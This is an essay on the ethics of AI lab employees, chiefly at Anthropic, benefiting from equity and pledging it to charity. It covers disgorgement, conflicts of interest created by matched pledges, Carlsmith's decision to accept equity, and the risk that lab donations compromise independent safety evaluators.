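In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, Goodin and Barry (2014) consider people who benefit from a wrong committed wholly by someone else. If these people can return the benefit to its rightful owner, their duty is fairly clear. Often they can't, and then it is much harder to say how much they should give up, who else should pay and who should receive the money. Goodin and Barry think disgorgement, or giving up the gain, is only part of the answer. When it isn't enough to compensate the victim, someone has to cover the rest, possibly from public funds.

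*The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that benefiting gives innocent beneficiaries a strong duty only if other factors are present. But if an AI lab is acting wrongly, employees who knowingly help it are not innocent, so they have at least as much reason as innocent beneficiaries to give up their gains.

We can't judge from the percentage an employee pledges whether they have given up enough. Suppose an employee makes $10 million from Anthropic equity and would have made $2 million in a harmless job. Joining Anthropic gained them $8 million, so if they donate half their equity, they are still $3 million better off than if they had never joined.

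But some of the $10 million might have been available without the wrong. If a more cautious Anthropic would have been worth 40 percent as much, only $6 million comes from taking excessive risks. Someone who gave away 80 percent, as the founders have promised to do, would have given up more than that. An early employee who gave half would fall $1 million short, and a newer one who gave a quarter would fall $3.5 million short. The 40 percent is invented, and critics who think no safe version of the company could have made money would put it at zero, which would leave even the founders' pledge $2 million short.

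Voluntary pledges also leave out many people who gained. About half the staff haven't joined the program, and outside investors own shares too. If the company did wrong, it should pay before its staff or investors do, as Wrongdoer should have paid before Recipient in the embezzlement case. A tax would be fairer than pledges because it would also apply to people who don't feel guilty.

Disgorgement works badly when the harm also reduces the gain. If an employee has $10 million in shares and an accident cuts the price by 80 percent, only $2 million is left for the victims. An employee who wants to keep money for future victims should sell the shares and invest in something else, as should a donor-advised fund that holds them. Even then, the gains could not cover a global disaster, because Anthropic's entire $1.5 trillion value at listing comes to less than $190 for each person on Earth.

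### Who should receive the money before anyone is hurt?

Nobody can yet return the gains to the victims of an AI catastrophe. In 2013, Goodin defended a rule that people should give up tainted gains to society's general pool of resources, which avoids the need to find the victims. That seems suitable for a risk that everyone shares, but the risk is worldwide and a government spends most of its budget on its own citizens.

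Reducing the risk would help everyone exposed to it, so safety research, independent testing and campaigns for regulation seem the most fitting uses of the money, if they work. But the match covers only charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which can't support political candidates. The match applies to only half of an early employee's equity, so someone with $1 million in shares can direct at most $2.5 million to such charities, or at most $1 million to politics. Thomas thinks his own pledge may have been a mistake, because political giving might do enough good to outweigh the match and the tax advantages.

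Much of the money will probably go to global health instead. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with close ties to many Anthropic staff, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more money to come in for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been arranging a larger supply of the phones its recipients need to receive payments.

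Donating to malaria prevention addresses the complaint that an employee is keeping the profits, but not the complaint that they helped to endanger people. If a factory owner lets chemicals leak into a town's water and then builds a hospital abroad, the townspeople still have a grievance because their water is no safer. This is true even if the hospital does more good than the leak does harm.

Donations could save more lives than the donor's work puts at risk. Suppose an employee's pledge and its match come to 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at the listing price, and that charities can save a life for $5,000. The money would save 3,320 people. If the employee's work raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it would cause 800 deaths on average, fewer than the donation would prevent. If it raised the chance by 1 in a million, it would cause 8,000. The employee can't know which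 effect is larger, because nobody can measure such small differences in risk.

Hansson thinks a system of risk-taking must benefit each person it exposes, so he would not be satisfied even if the total benefits outweighed the total harms. A child who would otherwise have died of malaria may well be better off because of the lab and its donors, but a farmer who gets nothing from either still faces the same risk.

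Employees who think Anthropic is acting rightly have nothing to make up for, and can reasonably give wherever the money will do most good. Giving cash to the poorest people also fits Amodei's stated aim of reducing inequality. It is a poor answer only if he or his staff use it to defend themselves against the charge of imposing risk.

### When a pledge increases the stake

An employee who gives shares away may still care about their price, because a fall in price also reduces the value of the gift. Suppose someone with 100,000 shares pledges 50,000 of them with a 3-for-1 match. Charities will receive 200,000 shares, and the employee will keep 50,000. If the price then falls by $16, the employee loses $0.8 million and the charities lose $3.2 million. The pledge has halved the employee's personal stake but raised the number of shares whose value they care about from 100,000 to 250,000.

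That total assumes the employee cares as much about a dollar for charity as about a dollar of their own. More generally, let *N* be the number of shares they started with, *f* the fraction they pledge, *m* the number of shares the company adds for each one pledged, and *w* the value they put on a charitable dollar compared with one of their own. Their total stake is then equivalent to owning

*N* × [(1 − *f*) + *f*(1 + *m*)*w*]

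shares. This is smaller than *N* only if *w* is less than 1 ÷ (1 + *m*). At 3-for-1, a pledge reduces the stake only for people who care less than a quarter as much about the charity's money as about their own. The table shows the stake for someone who starts with 100,000 shares.

| Value of a charitable dollar | Half pledged, 3-for-1 match | A quarter pledged, 1-for-1 match | 80% pledged, no match |
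|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 20,000 |
| $0.25 | 100,000 | 87,500 | 40,000 |
| $0.50 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| $1 | 250,000 | 125,000 | 100,000 |

The match therefore increases the stake most for generous employees, who might otherwise be the least likely to put their own money ahead of safety. An unmatched pledge like the founders' reduces the donor's stake unless they care about charity at least as much as about their own wealth. But a founder who can revoke the pledge may still think of the shares as their own.

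Some employees have increased their stake further. Thomas believes that many colleagues who sold shares early used the money to exercise more options, because they could then donate far more if the price rose. Exercising the options also exposed them to larger losses if the price fell.

### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology Anthropic was building had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He still planned to accept equity, but to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

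A reader objected that anyone evaluating Claude should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they find it unsafe to continue. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would greatly reduce it. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and the rest would give him security, more choice of future work and the means to help his family. He planned to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or the wider situation changed.

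Carlsmith's wish to donate is a better reason for accepting equity than for keeping it, since he can sell the shares and give away the money. His personal reasons are understandable, but they don't make the conflict of interest less serious. He also discussed paying safety staff entirely in cash without reducing their total pay. That seems better than expecting them to refuse equity, which would make safety jobs less attractive than other jobs at the company.

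In the comments, another Anthropic employee defended taking equity. He appears to be Thomas, whose forum profile contains the same commenter's later replies. He accepted that pledged shares are a source of bias because their value depends on Anthropic's success, but thought his own pledge added very little to that bias. His colleagues had pledged far more money to the causes he cared about, so he would have had about 99 percent of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he had pledged nothing.

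He is probably right about the size of his own contribution. At $95 a share, TechCrunch's estimates imply that staff pledges and the match cover about 800 million shares, so 200,000 shares would be 1 part in 4,000. But then an employee who cares about the same causes has nearly all of this bias even if they own no shares. Refusing equity would remove their personal stake but barely reduce the charitable one.

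The charitable stake could also support an argument against caution. The delay discussed earlier lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 and so saves 800,000 lives on average. If it also cut the share price by $16, charities would lose $12.8 billion across the whole program. At $5,000 a life, that money could save about 2.6 million people, so an employee might conclude that delaying the model would be wrong.

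That conclusion would be too quick, because charities would run out of ways to save lives for $5,000 each long before they had spent $12.8 billion, and the 800,000 figure leaves out future generations. The people at risk also haven't agreed to accept that risk so that donors can give more. But someone who would be ashamed to oppose a delay to get a bigger house might feel comfortable opposing it to help sick children, and so might check the argument less carefully.

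Thomas added that he had never noticed his equity influencing him when he argued for things that would cost Anthropic money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, and Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect this of him. He thought his friends, his colleagues and his secure, prestigious job biased him far more than his equity did. If he is right, that is a reason to guard against those influences as well.

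Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 with his wife, Cari Tuna. KSL reports that, according to their spokesperson, they did it to avoid personally profiting. This goes further than the founders' pledges, which only state an intention to give. But the transfer doesn't undo any help their investment gave Anthropic, and if they care about the nonprofit's work, they still have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit received the stake, so outsiders can't tell who will benefit.

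### Charities that depend on lab money

Money from lab employees could make AI safety organisations less willing to criticise the labs. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes a forum user who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of more powerful AI, would then receive little of this money.

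Donors could shift the whole field without asking anyone to keep quiet. Suppose five organisations think the labs are broadly on the right track and five think they should stop, and each has $2 million a year. If lab employees give the first five another $20 million a year, their share of the money rises from 50 percent to 75 percent. Politicians and journalists will then hear much more from that side, even though nobody has changed their mind.

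The danger is greatest for organisations that check the labs' work. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision and is married to Daniela Amodei, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares could therefore meet the rule while hoping that Anthropic shareholders will renew its grant.

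Some organisations refuse some donations to protect their independence. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it told Transformer that its limits are usually stricter than this. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large labs. Refusing donations can leave an evaluator with less money to test models.

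Defenders of the donations can point out that AI safety groups already depend heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it provides a concentrated share of the field's money, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. If 100 Anthropic employees each provided 1 percent of a group's budget, the group could annoy any one of them and risk only that 1 percent. This protection would be weaker if they all disliked the same report because it hurt their company, or if they all let Coefficient Giving choose which groups to fund.

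Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, has criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. He would be enthusiastic about employees spending money to improve their own industry, because they know it well, but he warns that paying people to hold you accountable is risky. Both points seem right, since employees may be good at spotting neglected research but are poorly placed to choose who judges their own company.

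The worry is much weaker for global health charities, which don't evaluate AI models and so have no criticism to soften. Their main risk is expanding in expectation of donations that might not arrive. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told reporters that effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. Many of them had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Anthropic is a real business, so charities are unlikely to have to return donations as some did after FTX, but a fall in its share price could still leave them short of money.

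Employees who want to fund honest scrutiny can make evaluators less dependent on them by changing how they give. If an evaluator needs $2 million a year, a donor who pays annually can withhold the next payment after a critical report. If the donor instead sells shares and gives $10 million at once, the evaluator can publish for five years without worrying about its income or Anthropic's share price. The donor could also let someone outside the industry choose the evaluator and decide whether to renew the grant.
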